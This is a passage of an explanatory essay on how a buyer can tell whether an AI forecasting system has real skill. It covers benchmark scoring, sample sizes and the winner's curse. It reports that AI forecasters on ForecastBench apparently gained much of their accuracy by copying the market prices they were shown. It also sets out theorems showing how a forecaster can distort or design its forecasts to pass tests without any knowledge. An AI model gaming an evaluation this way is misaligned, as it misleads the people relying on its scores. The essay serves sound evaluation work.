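ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price for each market question from ten days before their forecasts are due, so an AI system can easily do well by copying it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

Human forecasters use market prices too. Dominus quotes one superforecaster who wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." A sensible forecaster should take the price into account. But there is no market on the city's shelter beds, so a forecaster that gets its accuracy from market prices won't be accurate there.

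Dominus worked out what pure copying would earn on ForecastBench's market questions. These are the figures for about August 11, 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own plain AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price that forecasters saw | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
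| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the plain models, which can't search the web, did barely better than coin flips. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they would have done better to submit the price itself as their forecast.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually against the market price. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. The test used the price on the due date, which reflected ten more days of news than the price forecasters saw and had a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the earlier price. Dominus is therefore too harsh in saying that the entries lost to the price they "were shown". On the published leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries (75%) did no better than copying the earlier price.

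Without the correction, Cassi beats the due-date price by 0.022 (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017 (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for topping a leaderboard based partly on the same results.

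A little algebra shows where to look for real skill. If the forecaster says f, the market says m, and the outcome o is 1 or 0, then

forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score
= (f − o)² − (m − o)²
= (f − m)(f + m − 2o)

A forecaster that copies the market price (f = m) always scores 0. If the market price is 40% and the forecast is 60%, the forecaster gains 0.20 on the market when the event happens and loses 0.20 when it doesn't. It therefore comes out ahead only if such events happen more than 50% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. All of a forecaster's advantage over the market comes from questions where the two differ, so the shelter office should ask the vendor for a separate score on questions where they differed by at least ten percentage points, for example. There may not be many, because the price is already within five points of 0% or 100% on half of ForecastBench's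 market questions.

The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and it wrote in its explanations that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The test covered past decisions, so information about the outcomes could have leaked into the AI's forecasts despite the newspaper's controls. Good Judgment also reports that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by holding their forecast of a rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the superforecasters' Brier score on that decision was better by less than 0.01.

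### How a score fell when no forecast had changed

In April 2026 Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts since July 2024.

The explanation is in how ForecastBench converts a difficulty-adjusted score into an index:

index = (1 − √(C + d)) × 100

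Here d is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions. For the superforecasters, d is 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173, based on 57 resolved questions. C is the market's average Brier score over every market question in the benchmark. Adding C to d gives a number that looks like an ordinary Brier score.

In April C was about 0.056, which gives (1 − √0.0388) × 100 = 80.3. The markets had done worse on the questions that resolved next, and by August C had risen to about 0.077, which gives (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6. The superforecasters' lead over the market, d, did not change.

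Comparing index values from different dates can therefore put forecasters in the wrong order. Cassi's d of −0.022 gave it an index value of 76.6 in August, below the superforecasters' 80.3 from April, but the same d would have given it about 81.5 in April. Dominus recommends quoting d itself, which also shows directly whether a forecaster added anything to the price.

### Bots against professionals

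Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by collecting new ones. Each season in its FutureEval series, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answer the same questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, and the professionals answered 99 of these. The professionals had three days per question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last 90 minutes and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on the questions the professionals didn't answer. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that got lucky there.

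| Season | Bot team's points per question against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots would score −20 if the professionals gave a 70% probability to what happened and the bots gave 57%. They would score −0.26 if they gave 69.8% instead. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so equally good teams would nearly always end up at least that far apart. The change since spring could also easily be chance (p = 0.784), but the improvement since mid-2025 is much too large to dismiss as chance.

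This is better evidence than ForecastBench on the points that Good Judgment raised, because the human forecasts are new and the humans work together. However, the questions all resolve within months, and the bot team includes only selected bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. An office would normally buy one forecaster, not ten, so the individual rankings matter too. In those, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

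The Metaculus Cup deserves less weight, although it gets more attention. It is an open contest with about fifty or sixty questions a season. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called Laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Partway through the summer, one of Preseen's bots was 40th, and only two of the spring's ten best humans were in the top ten again.

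Much of the field in the Cup isn't really competing. When a bot came eighth in 2025, Wilson warned in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) that most entrants are amateurs, some of whom answer only a handful of questions, and that the Cup also awards points for coverage, which suits machines. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Metaculus bot it follows came 33rd among 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. The bot also came 33rd when compared with only the 54 people who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

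### Trading profits

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander writes that he believes the claims of two AI forecasting company founders. One told him that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and the other said that his was beating the stock market by 25%.

Profit is attractive evidence because it measures a trader against the market price, which is a hard baseline, and copying the price earns nothing. Suppose the price of an event is m and a trader gives it probability f. The trader puts a share f of the money on yes and the rest on no. If the event happens, the money is multiplied by f/m, and if it doesn't, by (1 − f)/(1 − m). Ignoring fees and limits on bet size, the logarithm of the trader's total growth over a series of such bets exactly equals the trader's total lead over the market in log score.

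Growing $35 to $2 million is a factor of about 57,000, or a natural logarithm of 10.95. That could come from a few very profitable bets or from many tiny advantages. Say the market gives 50% to events that happen 55% of the time, and the trader knows it. Each bet then adds about 0.005 to that logarithm on average, so the trader would need around 2,200 of them. At a few hundred bets a week, which Alexander thinks AI systems can manage, seven months is plenty of time. The trader's Brier score on those events would be 0.2475 against the market's 0.25, a difference too small to detect on most leaderboards.

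The founder's story, if true, is good evidence that his system could improve on some of Kalshi's prices, but weak evidence of how much. A trader can also skip every market where the price looks right, while the shelter office needs an answer to the question it has. Markets where $35 makes a difference may have few competent traders. Alexander asked the founder whether he could multiply his money by the same factor again, and he said no, because his system had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

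People whose bots lost money also don't usually talk about it at conferences, so the stories told there overrepresent the winners. A vendor that wants to use its profits as evidence should show complete statements for every account it has traded with, including the dates and prices of the losing bets.

### Is there room above the best humans?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes at length, doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They accept that machines can be far better than humans at chess, but argue that world events involve a lot of chance, which limits how accurate any forecaster can be. They think skilled humans are already close to that limit, particularly when they work in teams.

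If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says r, the expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). Better forecasting can shrink only the first term, because the second comes from unavoidable chance. Suppose the best humans average 0.083 on some set of questions. If chance accounts for 0.075 of that, a perfect forecaster would lead them by only 0.008. If it accounts for 0.040, the possible lead is 0.043, which would be very large by the standards of these contests. Nobody can measure the second term directly, because each event, such as an election, happens only once.

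The results so far are roughly what Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. Bots improved quickly until they reached the professionals, and as of summer 2026 the bot team hasn't passed them. The 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions are weak evidence against the argument, which is about geopolitics, not share prices or temperatures. But the bots drew close only this year, and two seasons are too few to show that they have stopped improving. A system that relies on market prices would also tend to stop improving near the market's accuracy, wherever the true limit was.

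The best reason to expect room for improvement is that human forecasters leave so much unread. de Neufville, a forecaster himself, says an AI model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If human forecasters routinely miss published facts like these, some of their error is avoidable. ForecastBench's market prices are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Ten more days of news cut the market's Brier score from 0.084 to 0.077, so some of what looks like chance on a given date is information that people will have soon afterwards. Nobody knows how much of that information a better forecaster could have found earlier.

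Alexander disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about most things but admits that he has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. That may be optimistic, because if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, even a flawless forecaster would beat the professionals by so little that only a very long record would show it.

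## How many forecasts it takes to rule out luck

A forecaster can beat a baseline by luck alone, especially over a short record. The number of forecasts needed to rule out luck depends on how large the forecaster's true lead is and how much the difference in scores varies from question to question.

Suppose an AI forecaster and a baseline have answered the same n questions. The AI's lead on each question is the baseline's Brier score minus the AI's. Let δ be the AI's true average lead, and let σ be the standard deviation of the leads, which measures how far a typical lead lies from the average. If the questions are independent, the average lead over n questions has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so estimating δ twice as precisely takes four times as many questions.

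Statisticians usually call a lead significant if its p-value is at most 5%, which takes an observed lead of at least 1.96 × σ/√n. A forecaster whose true lead was exactly that size would still miss the mark half the time. To reach it 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true lead has to be bigger by another 0.84 × σ/√n. That gives

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

n = 7.84 × σ²/δ²

| True lead in Brier score (δ) | Questions if σ = 0.08 | Questions if σ = 0.15 | Questions if σ = 0.25 |
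| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 130 | 440 | 1,230 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 1,760 | 4,900 |

The larger a forecaster's lead, the fewer questions it takes to rule out luck. Forecaster B, who sorted 100 events into likely and unlikely ones, beat the base rate by 0.107 with a σ of about 0.26, so about 45 questions would normally be enough to show that B was better. The shelter office can therefore hope to learn from a fairly short record whether the vendor's system beats a spreadsheet, but showing that it beats a good human team by 0.01 could take well over a thousand questions.

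### How large σ is in practice

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) shows that σ is at most the root-mean-square gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, an average that gives large gaps extra weight. When one forecaster says 60% and the other says 50%, the first gains 0.09 on the second if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't. Both results are 0.10 from their midpoint, the same as the gap between the forecasts. The office can therefore estimate a ceiling for σ before any question resolves.

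A σ of 0.15 therefore fits forecasters who typically disagree by 15 percentage points or more. Serious rivals often disagree by less. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2023) compared two sources of baseball forecasts, and the width of its error range implies a σ of at most about 0.08. The superforecasters' lead over market prices on ForecastBench, which had a p-value of 0.017 on 57 questions, implies a σ of roughly 0.06.

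As rivals get closer in skill, the lead shrinks faster than σ, so it takes more questions to tell them apart. On toss-ups, a forecaster who is always 10 points off trails a perfect one by only 0.01, with a σ of 0.10, so the formula gives 784 questions. For a forecaster who is 5 points off, it gives more than 3,000. MacKay calculates that the forecaster who is 10 points off still has a 16% chance of beating the perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400.

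Simulations with a wider mix of probabilities give similar results. In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 points on average beat a perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

All this assumes that both forecasters answered the same questions, so that subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect of question difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the resulting gain in precision "free". *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common way of adapting standard sample-size calculators to paired questions gives half the right number, 514 instead of 1,028 in one example. A vendor who made this mistake would run too short a test in good faith.

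### Many questions, one election

An AI system could build a long record by answering 2,000 questions in an afternoon, but many of those questions would depend on the same few events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 forecasts American politics and economics for 2025, including whether the government will resume collecting student loan payments. The coming presidential election affects many of the answers, so a forecaster that happens to favor the winner will look good on all of those questions.

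Suppose m questions depend on one event, and the score differences on any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth only

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty questions about an election count as three, and a thousand count as 3.3. If the correlation is 1, any number of them counts as one.

The loss can be large in real tests. On a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the uncertainty in a model's score compared with the usual formula. Making up for that would take nine times as many questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI code editing, ran each task 13 times. Depending on the model and the measure, those 13 runs were worth between one and about five independent ones, so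 reducing the uncertainty would have required more tasks rather than more runs.

Testing a forecaster on more unrelated subjects and over a longer period is the equivalent of adding more tasks. The answers to forty questions about this winter's shelter demand mostly depend on the same weather, so the office would learn more from four questions about each of the last ten winters.

### Winning by gambling

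Correlated questions also give contestants a reason to lie. Under a proper scoring rule, honest forecasts give the best expected score, but a contestant who wants first prize may have a better chance of winning with dishonest ones.

Paleka and colleagues show this with coins. A hidden fair coin decides whether each later flip has a two-thirds or one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster, who can't see the hidden coin, gives a 50% chance of heads every time and gets a log score of 0.69 (lower is better). A gambler says 67% every time and averages 0.64 if the hidden coin favors heads and 0.87 if it favors tails. The gambler's overall average is 0.75, worse than the honest forecaster's score. But over a long contest, the gambler beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If another gambler bets on tails, the honest forecaster will almost always lose to one of them.

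A forecaster can do the same with an election by picking a winner and answering every question as if that result were certain. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who said he had structured his answers "to maximize my probability of winning."

Forecasters can improve their chance of ranking near the top by distorting their forecasts, even when the questions are unrelated. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a five-question contest between a forecaster who knew the true odds and 30 ordinary contestants. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% when distorting two of the five forecasts. In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, some skilled forecasters took the question closest to 50% and changed their forecast for it to 0% or 100% at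 random. They reached the top five more often than equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly. Unskilled forecasters also reached the top five more often than the honest skilled ones, because their large errors sometimes happened to be in the direction of the actual outcome.

It isn't clear that AI forecasters gamble like this on purpose, but the same effect can occur without intent. If a company enters several systems with different political leanings, the election result will raise one of them in the rankings. Sempere and Lawsen suggest awarding prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, so that contestants benefit from improving their average score rather than their chance of coming first. A buyer can't change the prizes, but can ask for scores from several separate periods. As Paleka and colleagues point out, the forecasts must also be made on different dates, or the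 same election could be the main source of uncertainty in every period.

### The best of many

Picking the top scorer from a large group creates a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose 100 AI systems are exactly as good as the baseline, and each answers 100 questions with a σ of 0.15. If their luck is independent, the top scorer will lead the baseline by about 0.038 on average. Its expected lead on the next 100 questions is zero.

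The winner of a forecasting tournament may not be among the better forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated 100-question tournaments with 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The most likely winner ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the best forecasters never won. The best forecasters all gave nearly correct probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The scores of less accurate contestants varied more, and a few of them scored higher than the best forecasters because their errors happened to be in the direction of the actual outcomes.

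This extreme result depends on the best contestants being almost perfect. When even the best were off by 10 or 15 points, better forecasters won more often, though less reliably than one would expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real contestants read the same news. MacKay's experience still suggests that the problem is real. In the department's forecasting tournament on the 64 matches of the 2010 World Cup, MacKay won by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02.

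An old stock-tip fraud shows how picking a winner after the fact can make luck look like skill. A swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half of them that a share will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, and splits them again. After ten weeks, one person has seen ten correct calls in a row and is ready to pay for the eleventh. Ten out of ten would be strong evidence of skill in an adviser picked in advance, because someone guessing has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving it. Here it is no evidence of skill, because the scheme was certain to produce one such recipient. Even without fraud, if 1,024 people each guess at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets all ten right.

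The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of forecasters tested. With 100 forecasters, a p-value has to be below 0.0005 to count. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/100, the next with 0.05/99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Either method keeps the chance of one or more false alarms at 5% or less. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the forecasters who pass the test, which suits someone drawing up a shortlist.

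Correcting for 100 forecasters raises the 7.84 in the sample-size formula to about 18.7, so detecting a lead of 0.02 with a σ of 0.15 takes about 1,050 questions instead of 440. Knowing how many forecasters to count is harder. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every pairwise comparison between the models, not just those a user might want to report. A vendor that tried 100 versions and shows one should correct for 100, but a buyer may never hear about the other 99.

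If the office picks the vendor's best system from last year's scores and then scores only that system on new questions, it doesn't need to correct the new results for having picked the top scorer. Human superforecasters have passed this kind of test. Aldous quotes research in which they stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions for two years after they were selected, which is hard to explain by luck.

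### Betting against the forecaster

The sample-size formula assumes that the office decides in advance when to stop. In practice, staff will look at the record every month and be tempted to stop as soon as the result seems clear. Each look is another chance to mistake luck for skill. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2022), common tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one up to 15% of the time when the user could stop at will.

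There is a check without this problem, and it needs only a calculator. A skeptic starts with $1 of play money and bets against the forecaster at the forecaster's own odds. Suppose the forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, and the skeptic suspects that such events happen only 75% of the time. The skeptic puts 75 cents on yes and 25 cents on no. The dollar then becomes

- 0.75 / 0.90 = $0.833 if the event happens
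- 0.25 / 0.10 = $2.50 if it doesn't

and the skeptic bets the whole amount on the next question.

If the skeptic is right, about three of every four events happen, and the money grows by a factor of 0.833³ × 2.5 = 1.45 every four questions. At that rate it reaches $20 after about 32 questions, though with bad luck it could take more than twice as long. If the forecaster is right, nine in ten events happen, and the money roughly halves every ten questions.

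Twenty dollars is a good target because a skeptic betting against an accurate forecaster will rarely reach it. If the true chance is 90%, the dollar becomes 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = $1 on average, so each bet is fair. No plan for when to stop can turn a series of fair bets into an average profit. Suppose many skeptics each stop on reaching $20. If more than one in twenty got there, their money alone would bring the whole group's average above $1, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, however often the skeptic checks. Mathematicians call this bound Ville's inequality and the skeptic's money an *e-value*, meaning an amount that averages at most 1 if the claim under test is true.

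The guarantee holds only if the skeptic chooses each probability he bets without knowing the outcome, so when he checks an old record, he needs a fixed rule, such as "for every forecast of 90%, bet on 75%". He can bet a different probability on each question and learn from past results, but he can't leave out questions after seeing how they resolved.

Questions that are open at the same time may depend on the same event, which can make it unsafe to multiply their results. Suppose ten forecasts of 90% all depend on one election. Even if the forecaster is right, there is a 10% chance that all ten events fail to happen. A skeptic who started with $1 and multiplied the results would then have about $9,500 (2.5¹⁰), so an accurate forecaster would fail the check 10% of the time. The skeptic should instead divide the $1 equally among the ten bets, which limits the the total to $2.50. Henzi and Ziegel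 explain that e-values can always be averaged safely, but can be multiplied safely only if they are independent or come one after another.

The check is less sensitive than a test with a fixed number of questions because it allows stopping at any time. A skeptic's losses also don't show that the forecaster is right. If events the forecaster gives a 90% chance happen 95% of the time, a skeptic who bets as if the true rate were 75% loses money even though the forecaster is wrong.

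A similar bet can compare two forecasters. If one says 90% and its rival says 75%, the first has the better expected Brier score whenever the true chance is above 82.5%, halfway between them. So the skeptic, betting on the rival's 75%, must accept odds based on 82.5%. A dollar becomes $0.91 if the event happens and $1.43 if it doesn't. If the rival is exactly right, reaching $20 takes about 170 questions at the average rate of growth, compared with 32 to show that the 90% was wrong. Reaching $20 would show only that the rival was better on some of the questions.

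Choe and Ramdas developed a version that tests which forecaster was better on average, and tried it on 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019. They compared forecasts from the news site FiveThirtyEight with probabilities worked out from bookmakers' odds. The bookmakers' average Brier score was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027, with 95% confidence. The e-value against FiveThirtyEight was 2,979, which means a skeptic's $1 would have grown to $2,979, far beyond the $20 target.

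The bookmakers' lead over FiveThirtyEight became clear only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. The lead was small partly because baseball is hard to predict. Even a forecaster who gave every team a 50% chance trailed the bookmakers by only about 0.009, and FiveThirtyEight closed roughly four fifths of that gap.

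## Why a forecaster with no knowledge can pass some tests

A forecaster can pass a test without knowledge or luck if it designs its forecasts around the test. Game theorists have studied this since the 1990s, usually by imagining a weather forecaster who knows nothing about the weather and wants to seem like an expert.

They began with calibration, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Suppose it rains every second day. A small example in Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey compares three forecasters:

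| Forecaster | Says on dry days | Says on rainy days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| Perfect foresight | 0% | 100% | yes | 0 |
| Cautious | 10% | 90% | no | 0.01 |

A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated only if it rains on half the days. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster with no knowledge can be calibrated whatever the weather does.

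### Calibration on every possible sequence

Let the forecaster choose each forecast from a fixed list, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Its calibration score is the miscalibration part of its Brier score:

C = sum over each forecast p of (share of days given p) × (frequency of rain on those days − p)²

For any tolerance ε, however small, there is a randomized rule with a fine enough list that works on every infinite sequence of rainy and dry days. In the long run, C is below ε with probability greater than 1 − ε. The rule uses only past forecasts and past weather, and the probability comes from the forecaster's own coin tosses.

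The forecaster needs the coin tosses because an opponent who controlled the weather could defeat a predictable rule. The opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast would be badly wrong. When the forecaster randomizes, the opponent has to choose the weather before the coin lands, without knowing the forecast.

The proof in the 2011 survey treats forecasting as a game over a fixed number of days. One player, called Nature, picks the weather and tries to make C large, while the forecaster tries to make it small.

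1. Suppose Nature has to reveal its plan first. The plan may involve dice, but the forecaster can work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest number on the list. Over enough days the frequencies will be close to the forecasts. So the forecaster has a good reply to every plan.
2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both can randomize, a player loses nothing by revealing a strategy first, as long as the dice stay secret.
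3. The forecaster can therefore go first. Some single randomized strategy keeps the expected C small against every plan Nature could have, including every fixed sequence of weather.

Hart, who came up with this argument in 1995, calculates in *Calibrated Forecasts* (2022) that N³ days are enough to bring the expected average gap between forecasts and frequencies down to 1/N. About 1,000 forecasts are therefore enough for an ignorant forecaster to get within 10 percentage points, and 8,000 to get within 5. Hart also reports that several journals rejected the original paper because the result "cannot be true."

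The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't construct it. There are simple methods, though. Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives one for a forecaster who says only 25% (meaning anything up to 50%) or 75% (anything from 50% up). Suppose it has rained on 27 of the 60 days forecast at 75%, which is 3 fewer than half, and on 22 of the 40 days forecast at 25%, which is 2 more than half. Both groups are on the wrong side of 50%. The forecaster now says 25% with probability 3/5 and 75% with probability 2/5.

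If it rains, there is a 3/5 chance that the 2-day error grows by half a day and a 2/5 chance that the 3-day error shrinks by half a day. If it stays dry, the directions reverse. In both cases the larger changes to the squared errors cancel on average, because 2 × 3/5 = 3 × 2/5, and the expected sum of the squared errors grows by only 1/4. (If one group is already on the right side of 50%, the forecaster uses that group's forecast.) After 10,000 days the sum averages at most 2,500, so a forecaster who knows no meteorology can keep a typical error to no more than 50 days, or 0.5% of the record.

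A tester could make the check harder by looking separately at Mondays, or at days after rain. But according to Foster and Vohra, Sandroni and two colleagues proved that an ignorant forecaster can eventually be calibrated on all such subsets at once, including every subset a computer program could pick out in advance. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help the tester either. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also shrinks to zero under every other bounded proper score.

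Calibration still has some value to a user. Foster and Hart show that people who act on calibrated forecasts would not do better in the long run by consistently reading "30%" as some other number.

### Sandroni's theorem

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem with calibration extends to any test that takes a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes and returns a pass or a fail after a finite number of questions. Call an expert truthful if it knows the real probability of every event and states it. If a truthful expert would pass the test with at least 95% probability, whatever the real probabilities are, then a forecaster who knows only the test can also pass with at least 95% probability on every possible sequence of outcomes.

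If a forecaster knew the process that generates the outcomes, it could state the true probabilities and pass the test as a truthful expert would. By the minimax theorem, some randomized strategy does as well without that knowledge, whatever the process is.

The skeptic who bets play money against a forecaster is running a test of this kind, because an accurate forecaster has at least a 95% chance of keeping the skeptic below $20. If the skeptic bets only against forecasts of 90%, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass by never forecasting 90%.

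A test that requires beating a baseline can be just as weak. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) considers a test that a forecaster passes by giving the actual outcomes a higher probability than the baseline did. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, with 1,024 possible lists of answers, and the baseline is 50% on each question. The forecaster picks one list at random and forecasts as if it won't come up. It gives the list's first answer a probability of 49.95% instead of 50%, and as long as the outcomes keep matching the list, it gives each next answer a lower probability than the last. After the first mismatch, it copies the baseline. It fails the test only if all ten outcomes match the list, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

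This forecaster beats the baseline on 1,023 of the 1,024 lists, so it passes 99.9% of the time. Like a roulette player who doubles the stake after every loss, it has a near-certain small gain and a tiny chance of ruin. In the one bad case, it gives 0% to something that happens. In the others, its lead in log score is only about 0.0001 per question. A customer told only that it beat the baseline would not see how unimpressive that lead is.

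Keeping the test secret can help only if the forecaster can't list the likely tests. Foster and Vohra point out that a secret test is, to the forecaster, a lottery over tests it can imagine. If a truthful expert would probably pass each of those tests, it would probably pass the lottery too, so by Sandroni's theorem an ignorant forecaster can also probably pass it. The forecaster may not need to guess how likely each test is. Suppose it can narrow the secret down to five tests, each of which fails a truthful expert at most 1% of the time. A truthful expert would then pass all five with at least 95% probability, so an ignorant forecaster can treat "pass all five" as a single test and pass it 95% of the time.

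### Testing forecasters against each other

The most practical way around this problem is to test more than one forecaster. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes *cross-calibration*, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% passes when tested alone. But if it rains on every day when that forecaster says 50% and a rival says 100%, the first forecaster fails and the rival passes. A truthful expert passes this test whatever the others do. An ignorant one fails except in a set of worlds that is "small" in a topological sense, which doesn't mean the set is improbable.

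*Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) uses an even simpler test to compare two forecasters. After each event, the tester divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability the other gave, then multiplies these ratios together. In the rain example, a forecaster with perfect foresight doubles its lead every day and is ahead by 1,024 to 1 after ten days. If one of the two knows the true probabilities, the test identifies that forecaster within a fixed time, unless the other's forecasts are also close to the truth, in which case it hardly matters which one the customer hires.

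Comparing forecasters works because one step in the minimax proof no longer holds. A forecaster with no knowledge, tested alone, can treat Nature's plan as a random draw from all the possible plans and forecast the average. Any test that passes truthful experts must pass this forecaster too, because a truthful expert might have given the same forecasts. But a rival who knows which plan Nature drew will forecast better than the average.

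A comparative test works only if at least one of the forecasters is informed. Barreras and Riascos (2016), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, report that Olszewski and Sandroni have shown that two ignorant forecasters can independently pass such a test, even with unlimited data. So beating weak systems doesn't show that a forecaster is informed.

The forecasters also mustn't see each other's answers. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) shows how a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can exploit a rival whose forecasts are visible. Each time the rival gives a 70% chance of rain, the forecaster reports how often it rained on the earlier days when the rival said 70%. In the long run, this scores at least as well as the rival would have with its calibration errors removed.

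### Other ways out, and what they cost

A tester with only one forecaster can use a test that doesn't guarantee a pass to every truthful expert. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) describes a test in which the tester starts with her own beliefs, updates them as outcomes arrive, and checks the expert's forecasts against them. According to her beliefs, this test has a high probability of exposing an ignorant forecaster, but it fails true experts in cases where she would soon have learned the probabilities herself. This seems a small loss because she didn't need an expert in those cases.

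She can also rule out some possibilities in advance. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and is either 90% or 10%. An ignorant forecaster can't average the two and say 50%, because she will reject that at once. It has to pick one, and a few weeks of weather will expose a wrong choice. Pomatto works out exactly which restrictions are strong enough to expose an ignorant forecaster. But if she is wrong about what is possible, she will reject an expert who is right.

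A tester can also examine what the forecaster would have said in circumstances that never arose. For example, an expert might have to hand over a complete theory of swans, with a probability for every possible sequence of black and white ones. For each theory, the tester finds a number n so large that the theory gives less than a 5% chance to "the first n swans are white, but a black one turns up later." She rejects the theory only if that happens, so she rarely rejects a true one. An ignorant expert can draw a theory at random, but if a long enough run of white swans is followed by a black one, the tester will reject nearly every theory the expert might have drawn.

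*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a more powerful test along these lines. The test may need an enormous run of white swans, and no deadline works for every forecaster. The tester also can't save effort by using only the forecasts actually made, because Shmaya proved that ignorant forecasters can pass essentially any such test, even one with no deadline.

Faking can also require too much computation. Foster and Vohra describe a test by Fortnow and Vohra in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. The tester can check the multiplication quickly, but an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Bed counts don't encode factorizations, though, and faking calibration takes almost no computation.

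### Contracts that only experts would accept

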